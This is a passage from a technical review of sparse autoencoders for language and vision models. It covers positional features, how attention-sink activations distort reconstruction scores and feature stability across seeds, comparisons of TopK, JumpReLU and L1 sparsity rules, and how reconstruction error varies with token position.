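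Most of Gemma's dense features that are active on more than 30% of tokens have a partner whose encoder and decoder directions are nearly opposite to their own. Together, the two features can represent both directions along a single line. If the SAE also represents position this way, it is using the first of the two options above, with few atoms that are active very often. That option suits a steady trend along one line, because a single pair covers it and at most one or two features are active at a time. GPT-2's position embeddings curve through many dimensions, so covering them would take more pairs.

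Dense features do not seem to be an artifact of SAE training. When the researchers removed the directions of the dense features from Gemma's layer 25 activations and trained a new SAE on the remainder, hardly any new dense features appeared. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary features did not have this effect. However, the experiment did not test positional features separately, and many of the dense features at layer 25 relate to predicting the next token rather than to position.

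The exact distance a feature tracks is also hard to determine. Full stops and newlines often occur together, so a feature that correlates with the distance to one usually correlates with the distance to the other. An SAE could mix the two directions without harming its reconstruction, especially because both features would be active much of the time. The paper explains fewer than half of the dense features, and its classification covers one model with one dictionary size and one sparsity level per layer.

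### Position relative to a boundary

The distance from the start of a sentence behaves differently from absolute position when the text moves. Let $b(t)$ be the position where the current sentence starts. The relative position is

$$r(t) = t - b(t)$$

If a sentence starts at position 12 and each word is one token, its third word is at position 14, so $r = 2$. Inserting 20 tokens before the sentence moves its start to position 32 and the word to position 34, so $r$ is still 2. A feature that depends only on $r$ has the same activation on the word as before. A feature for position 14 now fires on whatever token is there instead.

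Relative position is no obstacle to sharing a dictionary, because the same atom can mark the start of a sentence anywhere in a text. Conditioning the dictionary on $t$ would not help much, since $t$ doesn't determine where the last sentence began. Relative features still use part of the sparsity budget, but they describe something about the text.

The most detailed account of such features is by Gurnee and colleagues, who studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model has to compute the number of characters already in the current line from tokens alone. The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged each feature's activation at each character count. Their dictionary was a crosscoder with 10 million features. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE whose features span several layers.

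Ten of these features respond to the character count within a line. Each is active over its own range, for example 35 to 55 characters for one and 45 to 65 for another, and the ranges widen as the count increases. For most counts, two features are active. GPT-2's positional features also cover early positions more finely than later ones, but the character count restarts after every newline.

The ten features approximate a continuous curve. The researchers averaged the residual-stream vectors after the second layer for each of the 150 character counts, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between the averages. Reconstructing the vectors from the ten features alone gave nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the atoms. The model uses this information to predict line breaks. Removing the six-dimensional space harmed its predictions substantially only where the next token was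 a newline, and replacing the count within the space changed whether the model broke the line.

An SAE could in principle divide such a curve more finely as its dictionary grows, and use many atoms for one quantity. Gurnee and colleagues compared dictionaries of three sizes and found features with very similar ranges in all of them. They suggest that the start of the line anchors where the ranges fall. Some splitting still occurred, with several features covering the same range but preferring lines of different widths. Whether the number of absolute positional features in GPT-2 would be equally stable is an open question.

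The model computes the count by attending to the last newline. Several heads in the first layer attend mostly to the newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spread their attention over the tokens that follow it. The heads make this change at different distances from the newline, so their combined output indicates how long the line is. The string "@@", which separates sections in files that list code changes, can disrupt this method. When the researchers inserted it into ordinary wrapped text without changing the line length, some heads attended to it as well as to the newline, and the model became less likely to break the line where it should.

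The model therefore infers character count from the text, and the type of boundary matters. Gemma's paragraph features did not react to newlines that the researchers added purely for formatting, which suggests that they follow real paragraph breaks, whereas Haiku's line features depend on formatting newlines.

### Rows and columns in vision transformers

In vision transformers, researchers can remove the positional features and measure how much information about position remains, which is hard to do with text. These models cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026), in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, studied models with a grid of 14 × 14 patches, or 196 positions. Four of the models use learned absolute embeddings and differ in how they were trained. For each of these four, the researchers trained a TopK SAE on the vectors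 entering the third block, with 3,840 features, of which up to 64 can be active per token.

For every position on the grid, they kept the feature most selective for its row and the one most selective for its column. They measured selectivity as the feature's average activation in its most active row or column, divided by its average over the whole grid. A feature that fires equally in two of the 14 rows and nowhere else scores 7. The features they kept had average scores between 5.2 and 9.8. Many positions share the same features, so they kept only 18 to 24 per model.

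In the first model, nine of the ten row features each cover one or two adjacent rows, and nine of the ten column features do the same for columns. An SAE with one feature per patch would need 196 features. Coding rows and columns separately takes about 20, but two features are then active for each patch instead of one.

To measure how much information about position these features carry, Mannes and colleagues trained linear classifiers, or probes, to identify a patch's exact position from its vector. They first shuffled the patches' contents so that a probe could not rely on the sky usually being at the top. The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent. Guessing would score 0.5%.

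| Change to the vectors | Supervised | DINO | AugReg | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SAE reconstruction, all features kept | 100.0 | 96.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Similar non-positional features set to zero | 100.0 | 96.1 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Positional features set to zero | 16.6 | 5.9 | 28.4 | 8.8 |
| Positional features set to zero, SAE error added back | 67.2 | 84.4 | 93.2 | 57.0 |

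The features in the third row fire about as often and as strongly as the positional ones, so removing active features does not by itself explain the drop in the fourth row. Accuracy also stayed low in all later blocks. The model adds its position embeddings only at the input and apparently cannot recover the positional information afterwards.

In the last row, where the SAE's error is restored, the probes could again identify most positions, so a good deal of information about position must lie outside the SAE's reconstruction. Even a complete list of the dictionary's positional features would therefore miss some of the positional information in the activations.

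The row and column features are largely independent. Setting only the row features to zero lowered the share of variance explained by a row probe from 0.99 to between 0.14 and 0.52, depending on the model, while the share for a column probe stayed at 0.92 or above. Setting the column features to zero had the reverse effect, with the column probe falling to between 0.13 and 0.71.

The models also rely on these features to recognise objects. In three of them, exchanging the positional features between patches of the same image lowered classification accuracy by 24 to 31 percentage points more than exchanging them with the patch at the same position in another image, which lowered it by at most 0.7 points. The second exchange leaves each patch's encoded position unchanged, so the larger drop comes from wrong positions and not from the exchange itself.

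Mannes and colleagues found no comparable features in the two vision transformers with RoPE that they searched, where the most selective features scored no higher than 3.4. The SAE was also less reliable there, because in one model its reconstruction alone noticeably changed the similarity between neighbouring patches. These models still encode position. Probes at the fifth block identified the row or column with 95 to 100% accuracy for patches at the edge of the image, but only 14 to 56% for interior patches. RoPE provides only the offsets between patches, so the edge of the image has to serve as the fixed point, much as the first token does in a text.

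## What attention-sink tokens do to a shared dictionary

The vectors of attention sinks can be so long that a few of them account for most of the variance in an SAE's training data. Suppose the first token of every 128-token text has the value 100 along one direction, and all other tokens have 0. The variance along this direction is

$$\frac{1}{128}\cdot\frac{127}{128}\cdot 100^2 \approx 77.5$$

If the variance in all other directions adds up to 5, this direction accounts for 94% of the total variance. In texts of 2,048 tokens, its variance falls to 4.9 and its share to 49%. The sink's vector is the same in both cases, and only the proportion of first tokens in the data differs.

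Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that massive activations barely vary between texts, so real ones come close to this simple picture. The first principal component (PC1), the direction along which activations vary most, therefore mainly separates sinks from other tokens.

An SAE minimises squared error, so the directions with the most variance matter most in training. In the 128-token example, leaving out the sink direction would add about 15 times as much squared error as leaving out everything else.

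In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied the consequences in ten models: GPT-2, four Pythia models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They collected 5 million activation vectors from the middle layer of each model on Wikipedia text. Each passage was a separate text, cut off at 128 tokens, and many were shorter. A sample of 128 passages averaged 77 tokens for GPT-2, so about one in 77 of its vectors came from a first token.

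Their standard SAE uses TopK to keep 64 features per token. It has four times as many atoms as the activation has coordinates, or 3,072 atoms for GPT-2. Training uses 20,000 batches of 4,096 vectors, which covers each vector about 16 times. For most models, they trained five SAEs with different random seeds.

In these middle layers, PC1 accounted for about 70% to 99.9% of the variance. The model learns this structure in training. In Pythia-160M, PC1's share rises from 5% at the embeddings to 93% after the fourth layer, while in untrained copies it stays at about 5% throughout.

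### Reconstruction scores that hide errors

The usual error measure, FVU, can look excellent when PC1 dominates. To see why, let $v_1$ be the unit vector along PC1 and $w_1$ its share of the variance. The error $e = x - \hat{x}$ has a part along $v_1$ and a part $e_\perp$ perpendicular to it, so by Pythagoras

$$\lVert e \rVert^2 = (v_1^\top e)^2 + \lVert e_\perp \rVert^2$$

The variance splits in the same way. Dividing each part of the error by the variance in the same directions gives one FVU for PC1 and one for everything else, which is the content FVU. The total is their weighted average:

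$$\mathrm{FVU} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{content}}$$

Delisle and Tan found that their SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, with less than 0.3% of the total error along it. The first term is then negligible, which leaves

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{content}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}}{1 - w_1}$$

Suppose an SAE in the opening example reconstructs the sink exactly and leaves 20% of the other variance unexplained. Its content FVU is 20% at both text lengths, but its FVU is 1.2% with 128-token texts and 10% with 2,048-token texts.

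On held-out text, the approximation was accurate to within 0.2% for all nine models in the test.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | FVU | Content FVU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 0.037% | 33.0% | 891 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 31.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 30.6 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 1.0% | 14.9% | 14.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
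| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

The SAEs for Qwen explain 99.96% of the variance but miss a third of the variance outside PC1. Of the nine models, Qwen has the lowest FVU and the highest content FVU.

FVU can still rank SAEs trained on the same activations, because the factor $1/(1-w_1)$ is the same for all of them. The ratio of content FVU to FVU is 1.246 for each of four Gemma Scope SAEs that differ in width and sparsity at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The problem arises when comparing models, layers or context lengths, because $w_1$ can differ between them.

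Despite its name, content FVU also covers positional information. Delisle and Tan removed PC1 from GPT-2's activations, and a linear regression on what remained still explained 83% of the variance in the logarithm of a token's position. A dictionary could therefore achieve a low content FVU partly by reconstructing the smooth position curve in GPT-2's activations.

### Many ways to build one direction

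A TopK SAE can reconstruct a dominant direction equally well with many different sets of atoms. Take a sink vector $x = (100, 0, 0)$, with PC1 as the first coordinate. One way to build it is with the atom $(1, 0, 0)$ at an activation of 100. Another way uses two atoms, each at an activation of about 83.3:

$$83.3\,(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0) + 83.3\,(0.6,\ -0.8,\ 0) \approx (100,\ 0,\ 0)$$

The parts of the two atoms outside PC1 cancel. Both solutions have zero error and fit easily within the limit of 64 features. TopK limits only how many features are active and doesn't penalize large activations, so it doesn't favor either solution.

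More generally, let $u$ be any unit vector perpendicular to $v_1$ and $\theta$ any angle between 0 and 90 degrees. Then

$$a\,v_1 = \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(\cos\theta\, v_1 + \sin\theta\, u) + \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(\cos\theta\, v_1 - \sin\theta\, u)$$

for any positive $a$. Every choice of $\theta$ and $u$ gives another exact solution, and larger groups of atoms add further possibilities.

A second SAE might use the atoms $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, 0, -0.8)$. Their cosine similarity with each atom of the first pair is only 0.36, so a comparison would find no matching features even though both dictionaries reconstruct the sink exactly. Delisle and Tan prove that exact solutions can be arbitrarily dissimilar when the data vary only along one direction. In real activations, the atoms may also have to represent other things, which could favour some solutions over others.

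Removing only one atom of a pair unexpectedly adds a false component to the reconstruction, as well as losing part of the true one. Without its second atom, the first pair's reconstruction becomes $(50, 66.7, 0)$, which has half of the sink's PC1 value and a large value in a direction where the original had none. Removing both atoms gives $(0, 0, 0)$, which loses PC1 entirely but adds no false component.

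This error grows as the atoms tilt further from PC1. If their cosine similarity with PC1 is 0.1, each needs an activation of 500, and removing one leaves an error of length 500, five times the length of the original vector. A feature can therefore seem very important only because it was cancelling parts of other features.

### Unstable features at the top of the ranking

Researchers often find the features that matter most to a language model by setting one feature at a time to zero and measuring how much the model's prediction loss rises. Delisle and Tan ranked features this way and checked how many had a match in an SAE trained with another seed. Two features match if the cosine similarity of their atoms is at least 0.7.

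| Model | Matched features, whole dictionary | Matched features, top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6% | 5.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 47.8% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.2% | 39.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 47.0% | 47.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 58.1% | 87.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.1% | 92.0% |

In seven of the ten models, the top 50 features were less likely to have a match than features in the dictionary overall. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 had no match.

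The unstable features at the top are mostly what Delisle and Tan call tiles, features whose atoms point partly along PC1. Each SAE has 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of its active dictionary. At most 2.6% of these tiles have a match in another SAE, while features with almost no PC1 component match at the normal rate. A few SAEs also have a feature that points mostly along PC1, and this feature recurs with every seed.

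On sink tokens, which have massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active features are tiles in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen. These features point partly along PC1. On ordinary tokens, only about 3 of the 64 are tiles in GPT-2 and 1 in Pythia-1.4B, but Qwen still has 27, or over 40%.

A larger dictionary did not reduce the number of tiles. GPT-2's SAEs had about 65 tiles whether the dictionary had 1,536, 3,072 or 6,144 atoms. Halving the feature budget from 64 to 32 lowered the number of tiles to 35, but doubling it to 128 raised the number only to about 70.

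The starting weights strongly affect which solution an SAE finds. When Delisle and Tan started one atom along PC1 and then let it train freely, the typical number of tiles in GPT-2 fell from 65 to 1, and the share of matched features in the top 50 rose from 5.5% to 68%. But using fewer atoms for the sink did not by itself produce a better dictionary, since content FVU worsened from 14.9% to 16.5% and about a quarter fewer features stayed active.

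### Is the damage real?

Several experiments support the explanation that removing a tile disrupts a cancellation. Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top-50 feature that lies outside PC1, which leaves the reconstruction of PC1 unchanged. In GPT-2, this caused 97% as much damage as removing the whole feature, compared with 92% in Qwen and 88% in Pythia-1.4B. Removing only the part along PC1 caused about 1% as much damage in GPT-2.

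They also measured cancellation directly. For each group of features close to PC1, they added up the squared lengths of the individual contributions outside PC1 and divided the sum by the squared length of the combined contribution. Contributions that neither cancel nor reinforce one another would give a ratio of about 1. The ratio was 1.9 in Gemma 2 9B and 457 in Qwen, compared with 0.89 to 0.99 for random groups.

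However, the damage may be weak evidence of how the language model normally works. Many tiles are active together on sinks, so setting one to zero creates a vector the model would not normally encounter. When Delisle and Tan replaced a feature's positive activations with other positive values from the same feature, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 features had a match, up from 5.5%. The change helped less in Pythia-1.4B, where only 27.5% had a match. The choice of intervention therefore explains most of the problem in GPT-2, but not in every model.

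In GPT-2, most of the damage also affects a single prediction in each text, that of the second token from the first. Excluding this prediction from the loss used for ranking raised the share of matched features in the top 50 from 5.5% to 70%, without retraining the SAEs. The features at the top of the original ranking had ranked high mostly because they worsened this prediction.

The instability affects only the top of the ranking. Among GPT-2's 300 most important features, 60% have a match, a higher share than in the dictionary as a whole. The top features are also the ones researchers are most likely to use, for example to trace how a model reaches an answer.

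The tiles are hard to interpret too. Delisle and Tan asked one language model to describe the 100 most important features and another to predict from each description where the feature was active. In Pythia-1.4B, these features scored 0.55 on average and 100 random features scored 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the two language models swapped roles, the scores were 0.67 and 0.73, so the gap depends heavily on which models are used.

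Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features contribute most to reconstruction in GPT-2. Their finding and these results can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Their data may have contained few or no first tokens, since their SAEs explained only 89% of the variance at a nearby layer and would probably have explained more than 99% if PC1 had held 97% of the variance and the SAEs had reconstructed it well. They also removed random groups of features rather than the most damaging individual features.

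### How the sparsity rule affects stability

If the problem is that TopK doesn't charge for large activations, an L1 penalty should reduce it. For an exact reconstruction with unit-length atoms, the activations must add up to at least the length of the vector:

$$\lVert x \rVert = \Big\lVert \sum_j f_j d_j \Big\rVert \;\le\; \sum_j f_j$$

The two sides are equal only if every active atom points in the direction of $x$. In the example, the total activation is 100 with the aligned atom and 167 with the pair, so an L1 penalty favours the aligned atom.

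Delisle and Tan compared several sparsity rules at roughly similar sparsity. The table gives the percentage of top-50 features with a match. For this comparison, they ranked only 1,500 features per SAE, chosen for their large activations, so some TopK figures differ from those above.

| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 100 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10 | 14 | 12 | 98.5 |
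| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6 | 33 | 32 | 97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 62 | 61 | 97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90 | 90 | 75 | 95 |

The JumpReLU version here resets its thresholds on a schedule instead of learning them. Like TopK and BatchTopK, it limits only which features are active. All three have unstable top features in the first four models, while the L1 version has stable top features in every model.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that L1 is more stable than TopK in SAEs where PC1 probably did not dominate. In the L1 SAEs, with about 62 active features, 0.3% of features almost never recurred, compared with 9.8% in the TopK SAEs, with 64. Sinks are therefore not the only source of unstable features. The L1 SAEs explained less variance, however (83.3% against 89.2%).

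Adding a small L1 penalty to TopK may give stability without this loss. In GPT-2, it raised the share of matched features in the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%. The average number of active features fell only from 64.0 to 63.5, and content FVU improved slightly, from 13.94% to 13.87%.

The tiles remained under the penalty, although the inequality might suggest that one aligned atom would replace them. The number of features pointing partly along PC1 rose from 65 to about 1,300, and these features still made up 73% of the top 50. However, SAEs with different seeds now found similar features, and 72% had a match. The penalty may work mainly by making one solution better than the others, even if that solution still spreads PC1 over many atoms.

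An experiment with gated SAEs gives more direct evidence that activation size is responsible. These SAEs compute whether a feature fires separately from how strongly it fires, and their usual penalty applies to whether it fires. With that penalty alone, only 11% of the top 50 features in GPT-2 had a match. Delisle and Tan then added an L1 penalty on the activations. The share rose to 89% when this penalty adjusted only the parameters that set activation size, but was 10% when it adjusted only the encoder weights shared by both computations.

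The right strength for the penalty is hard to predict. In another GPT-2 experiment, which also limited the size of each training update, the strength that had worked well earlier left an average of only 0.05 active features per token, and the SAE reconstructed essentially none of the content.

TopK does not always produce tiles either. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of various sizes on GPT-2 after scaling every activation vector to the same length, and all of them learned a feature for the first position. Its most common activation was between 14.6 and 14.8, and these large values always occurred at the first token. However, the feature was active on about 30% of tokens, mostly with small values that seemed meaningless, so even a single atom for the sink took up one of the k active features on tokens elsewhere in the text.

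### First position or later tokens

PC1's dominance does not always come from the first position. Delisle and Tan excluded the first token of each text and recomputed PC1 from the remaining activations.

| Model | PC1's share, all tokens | PC1's share, first position excluded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with BOS | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without BOS | 98.2% | 91.3% |
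| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

In GPT-2, and in Llama with its usual BOS token, nearly all of the effect comes from position 0. In Pythia and Qwen, other tokens also have massive activations, and in several models delimiters have them. Llama without BOS also has them at later tokens, so the same correction could succeed or fail depending on whether BOS is present.

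Gemma 2 2B depends on the BOS token instead. Without it, PC1's share fell from 76.5% to 8.8%. In the original data, excluding the first position lowered the share only to 66.7%, but excluding special tokens as well lowered it to 14.9%. This is probably because padding filled the first position in many texts, so BOS came later in the array.

Delisle and Tan also tested whether a token's position is enough to predict the PC1 value that the model needs. They replaced each token's value along PC1 with either the average over all tokens or the average at its position, then measured the prediction loss.

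| Model | Original loss | Average over all tokens | Average at the same position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.00 | 3.19 | 3.01 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.15 | 3.69 | 3.29 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 |

For GPT-2, Llama and Gemma, using a fixed value at each position works almost as well as using the real one. A dictionary with a separate bias for position 0 could provide most of this benefit. For Qwen, the fixed values leave a large loss because they can't reproduce massive activations whose positions vary between texts.

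Vision transformers also have massive activations at varying positions, so a bias tied to the image's first patch would not help. In DINOv2, a model trained on unlabelled images, Delisle and Tan measured an FVU of 1.3% and a content FVU of 34.3%.

### Longer contexts and the limits of the evidence

Based on the opening example, we would expect sinks to matter less in longer contexts. Delisle and Tan tested three context lengths on a released SAE for layer 6 of Pythia-160M, with 32,768 atoms and a budget of 32 features.

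| Context length | PC1's share of variance | FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 87.6% | 2.4% | 19.4% |
| 512 tokens | 66.6% | 6.3% | 18.9% |
| 2,049 tokens | 33.0% | 11.9% | 17.8% |

As the context grows, the SAE's content FVU improves slightly. Its overall FVU still rises fivefold, because PC1 accounts for a smaller share of the variance.

The figures also agree well with the simple example. The variance along PC1 is 7.1 times the remaining variance at 128 tokens, 2.0 times at 512 and 0.49 times at 2,049. Each fourfold increase in length divides the ratio by about 3.5 to 4, as it would if every context had roughly the same number of sinks. Some sinks come after the first token. Excluding the first position lowered PC1's share of the total variance only to 80% at 128 tokens and 55% at 512, so later tokens must account for more than half of the variance along PC1 at those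 lengths.

This relationship gives a rough estimate for other models. If the number of sinks per context stayed the same, PC1's share would fall from 97% to about 70% for GPT-2 at 1,024 tokens, and to about 53% for Llama 3.1 8B at 2,048. In Qwen, it would still be about 97% at 2,048 tokens, and could be higher if longer texts contain more sinks.

The most extreme results for FVU and for unstable features come from texts of fewer than 80 tokens on average. Delisle and Tan repeated the test that excludes first positions, this time with a 512-token limit, but the texts averaged only 100 to 111 tokens, so the results hardly changed. The Pythia-160M test uses long contexts but evaluates an existing SAE. It is still unknown whether SAEs trained on 2,048-token contexts would have fewer tiles.

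Their dictionaries are also small, and their 5 million distinct vectors are few compared with billions in some other work. Doubling the dictionary didn't reduce the number of tiles, but they didn't test dictionaries with hundreds of thousands of atoms. More data alone may not make all features stable, because Gerasimov and colleagues found that about 8% of TopK features still almost never recurred after training on 10 billion tokens.

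The effect also depends on the layer. At the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 holds only 11% of the variance, so an SAE trained there has no dominant sink direction to reconstruct, and 96% of the top 50 features have a match.

PC1's share does not fully determine how unstable the top features are. The Gemma models, with shares of about 70% and 78%, show no instability in their top features, but in Pythia-70M, with a share of 82%, the top 50 match no more often than other features. Delisle and Tan suggest that Llama 3.1 8B is less affected than Qwen because its massive activations occur only at BOS. However, GPT-2's massive activations also occur only at the first position, and its top features are among the least stable. These comparisons come from one recent preprint, and its only replication so far is a second GPT-2 experiment by the same researchers.

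## Early positions under a sparsity budget shared by all

When a beginning-of-sequence token comes first, the vector at position 1 reflects a single word, while the vector at position 500 may reflect a whole page. Later vectors might therefore need more features, but a shared SAE applies the same sparsity rule at every position.

### What a summed penalty assumes

*Priors in Time* works out the assumption behind the rule by reading the training loss as a statement about probabilities. Leaving the bias aside, the loss for one text with codes $f_0, \dots, f_{T-1}$ is

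$$\sum_{t} \lVert x_t - W_{\text{dec}} f_t \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{t} S(f_t)$$

By Bayes' rule, the probability of the codes given the activations is proportional to the probability of the activations given the codes, times the prior probability of the codes. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum. The codes that minimise the loss are then the most probable ones, provided that the squared error comes from the first factor and the penalty from the prior. The prior must therefore be

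$$P(f_0, \dots, f_{T-1}) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_t S(f_t)\Big) = \prod_t \exp\big(-\lambda\, S(f_t)\big)$$

The prior has one factor per position, so the codes at different positions are independent. The factors are all the same function, so the codes have the same distribution at every position. The number of active features depends only on the code, so it also has the same distribution at every position, and ten active features are as likely at position 1 as at position 500.

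TopK and BatchTopK have no penalty, but the proof converts their limits into one with Lagrange multipliers, which put a price on breaking a constraint. For BatchTopK, this is only approximately right. If the total for a batch is fixed, a token that uses more features leaves fewer for the others, so the counts are not strictly independent. Replacing the fixed total with a constant price per feature removes this dependence and gives the same kind of prior as JumpReLU. (The paper's appendix instead penalises each token's distance from $K$, which BatchTopK does not do.)

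A prior influences the codes but doesn't fully determine them. A JumpReLU SAE can use 10 features at position 1 and 60 at position 500 if the extra 50 reduce the error enough to outweigh the added sparsity penalty. Only TopK turns the assumption into a hard limit. The proof shows that the sparsity rule ignores position, but we need measurements to tell whether this does harm.

### Effective dimension and the number of features

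*Priors in Time* compares the assumption with activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers took the vectors at one position from many texts, scaled them to unit length and estimated

$$d_t = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\big[(x_t^\top x_t')^2\big]}$$

where $x_t$ and $x_t'$ come from different texts. If the vectors are spread evenly over $k$ perpendicular directions, two of them coincide with probability $1/k$, and $d_t = k$. The measure is thus an effective number of dimensions.

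The estimate rose steadily with position. When the researchers shuffled the positions within each text, it stayed nearly constant. Shuffling gives every position the same distribution, so this result indicates that the rise is not an artefact of the estimator. The researchers conclude that activations become denser along a text and that the number of concepts needed to explain them changes.

The first part of this conclusion is better supported than the second, because $d_t$ describes the variety among texts and not the number of features on one token. Suppose there are four perpendicular features, and each token activates a random set of them at equal strength:

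| Active features per token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 4 | 3 | 1.7 | 1 |

Here the effective dimension falls as tokens use more features. The paper rules this out by assuming that the products of different features' coefficients average roughly zero. But SAE activations can't be negative, so their products can't average zero if the features ever fire together.

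A component that all texts share also has a large effect on $d_t$, since $d_t$ is computed without subtracting the mean. If unit vectors have a common component of length 0.5 and otherwise spread evenly over 1,000 dimensions, $d_t$ is about 16. Reducing the common component to 0.4 raises $d_t$ to about 38, even though the vectors occupy no new directions. A change in $d_t$ is good evidence that the distribution changes with position, but it doesn't show what budget each position needs.

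*Priors in Time* also proves that too small a budget can force an SAE to use different features for similar inputs. Suppose the activations near some point vary in $m$ directions, but the SAE may use only $K < m$ features. If the same $K$ features were active throughout the neighbourhood, the reconstructions would cover only $K$ dimensions and the error would be high. To keep the error low, the SAE must switch between sets of features within the neighbourhood. For example, one atom covers only a line, so covering a disc with $K = 1$ takes many atoms, each for a different part.

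If $m$ grows along a text, this splitting could get worse at later positions without much increase in error. But a rising $d_t$ does not show that $m$ exceeds the budget, because $d_t$ describes all texts together, while $m$ is the number of directions of variation around one point.

### Reconstruction error along a text

Two groups published error curves by position in 2024. Lieberum and colleagues evaluated their Gemma SAEs on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, leaving out special tokens. With about 131,000 features on the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, the steep early rise from near zero appears in all three places they examined. After that the curves differ:

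- **Attention outputs:** the error keeps rising but is essentially flat after 100 tokens.
- **MLP outputs:** it peaks at around the tenth token, then declines slightly.
- **Residual stream:** it keeps rising and levels off more gradually than for attention.

Lieberum and colleagues suggest that attention is most useful when it has a lot of earlier text to draw on, while MLPs mostly process short local patterns. The curves for other models, layers, dictionary sizes and sparsity levels had similar shapes. The effect on the language model's predictions was much noisier, though the damage also seemed slightly smaller at the first few tokens.

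A low error can mean there is little variation to reconstruct. Suppose the activations at position 1 have a variance of 1 and the SAE leaves an error of 0.3, while at position 500 the variance is 10 and the error is 2. The error is lower at position 1, but the SAE misses 30% of the variance there and only 20% at position 500. To compare how well the dictionary reconstructs activations at the two positions, we have to divide each error by the variance at its position.

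Gao and colleagues also found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct, in contexts of only 64 tokens. They hypothesize that the residual stream contains more features at later positions.

In Gao and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs, the first position has a particularly low normalised error. But when they replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions, predictions from the first token worsened significantly more than others in the layers where its vector is unusually long. If that vector is 20 times as long as an ordinary one, a normalised squared error of 0.25% leaves an error vector as long as an ordinary activation. Gao and colleagues suggest that the vector's large component mainly serves attention at later tokens. An SAE could then reproduce that component well and still lose the information used for the prediction at the first token.

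### Fixed and variable feature counts

TopK gives every token $K$ features. At an early position where three would be enough, the remaining $K - 3$ can only make small corrections, and they may be hard to interpret. At a position that needs more than $K$ features, the SAE has to leave some out.

This can affect how the dictionary represents position. The two densest features in Gao and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs track position. One is more active later in the context and fires on about 40% of tokens. The other is more active earlier, excluding the first position, and fires on about 35%. TopK probably cuts off their weaker activations, and both would likely fire more often without it.

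BatchTopK and JumpReLU let the count vary. For JumpReLU, the expected number of active features at position $t$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_t \rVert_0 = \sum_j P\big(z_{t,j} > \theta_j\big)$$

The thresholds $\theta_j$ are the same at every position, but the distribution of $z_{t,j}$ can change with position, and the number of active features changes with it. BatchTopK behaves the same way once a single threshold replaces the batch rule after training. This answers the objection that every position must use the same number of features.

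A variable feature count does not, and should not, make the error equal at all positions. With perpendicular atoms of unit length, a feature with activation $a$ reduces the squared error by $a^2$, so it is worth including only if $a^2 > \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty per active feature. If $\lambda = 1.44$, the activation must exceed 1.2. An early vector with a single activation of 3 then uses one feature and has no error. A later vector with activations 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 uses two features and has a squared error of 3. Both the count and the error rise, even though the selection is optimal at each position. The Gemma SAEs use JumpReLU, which lets the count vary, so their rising error is compatible with a well-chosen count. To check this, we would need the average count at each position alongside the error.

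With a shared threshold, the number of active features also depends on the length of the vector, not only on its content. With the same threshold of 1.2, activations of 3, 2 and 1 give two active features. Halving the vector reduces the activations to 1.5, 1 and 0.5, which leaves only one active feature, even though the vector still contains the same features in the same proportions. TopK would keep the same features in both cases. In BatchTopK training, long vectors can take a larger share of the pooled budget for the same reason.

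Letting the number of active features vary between tokens has a small measured benefit. For SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, *Priors in Time* reports a normalised error of 0.144 with TopK and 0.139 with BatchTopK on web text. BatchTopK's error was also 2 to 3% lower on stories and code. Gao and colleagues tested variable counts by replacing TopK with a fixed threshold after training. When they trained with two budgets at once, fixed and variable counts gave nearly the same reconstruction at equal average sparsity. After ordinary TopK training, the threshold did worse once the average count exceeded the training budget. They still consider it "likely suboptimal" to give every token exactly $K$ features.

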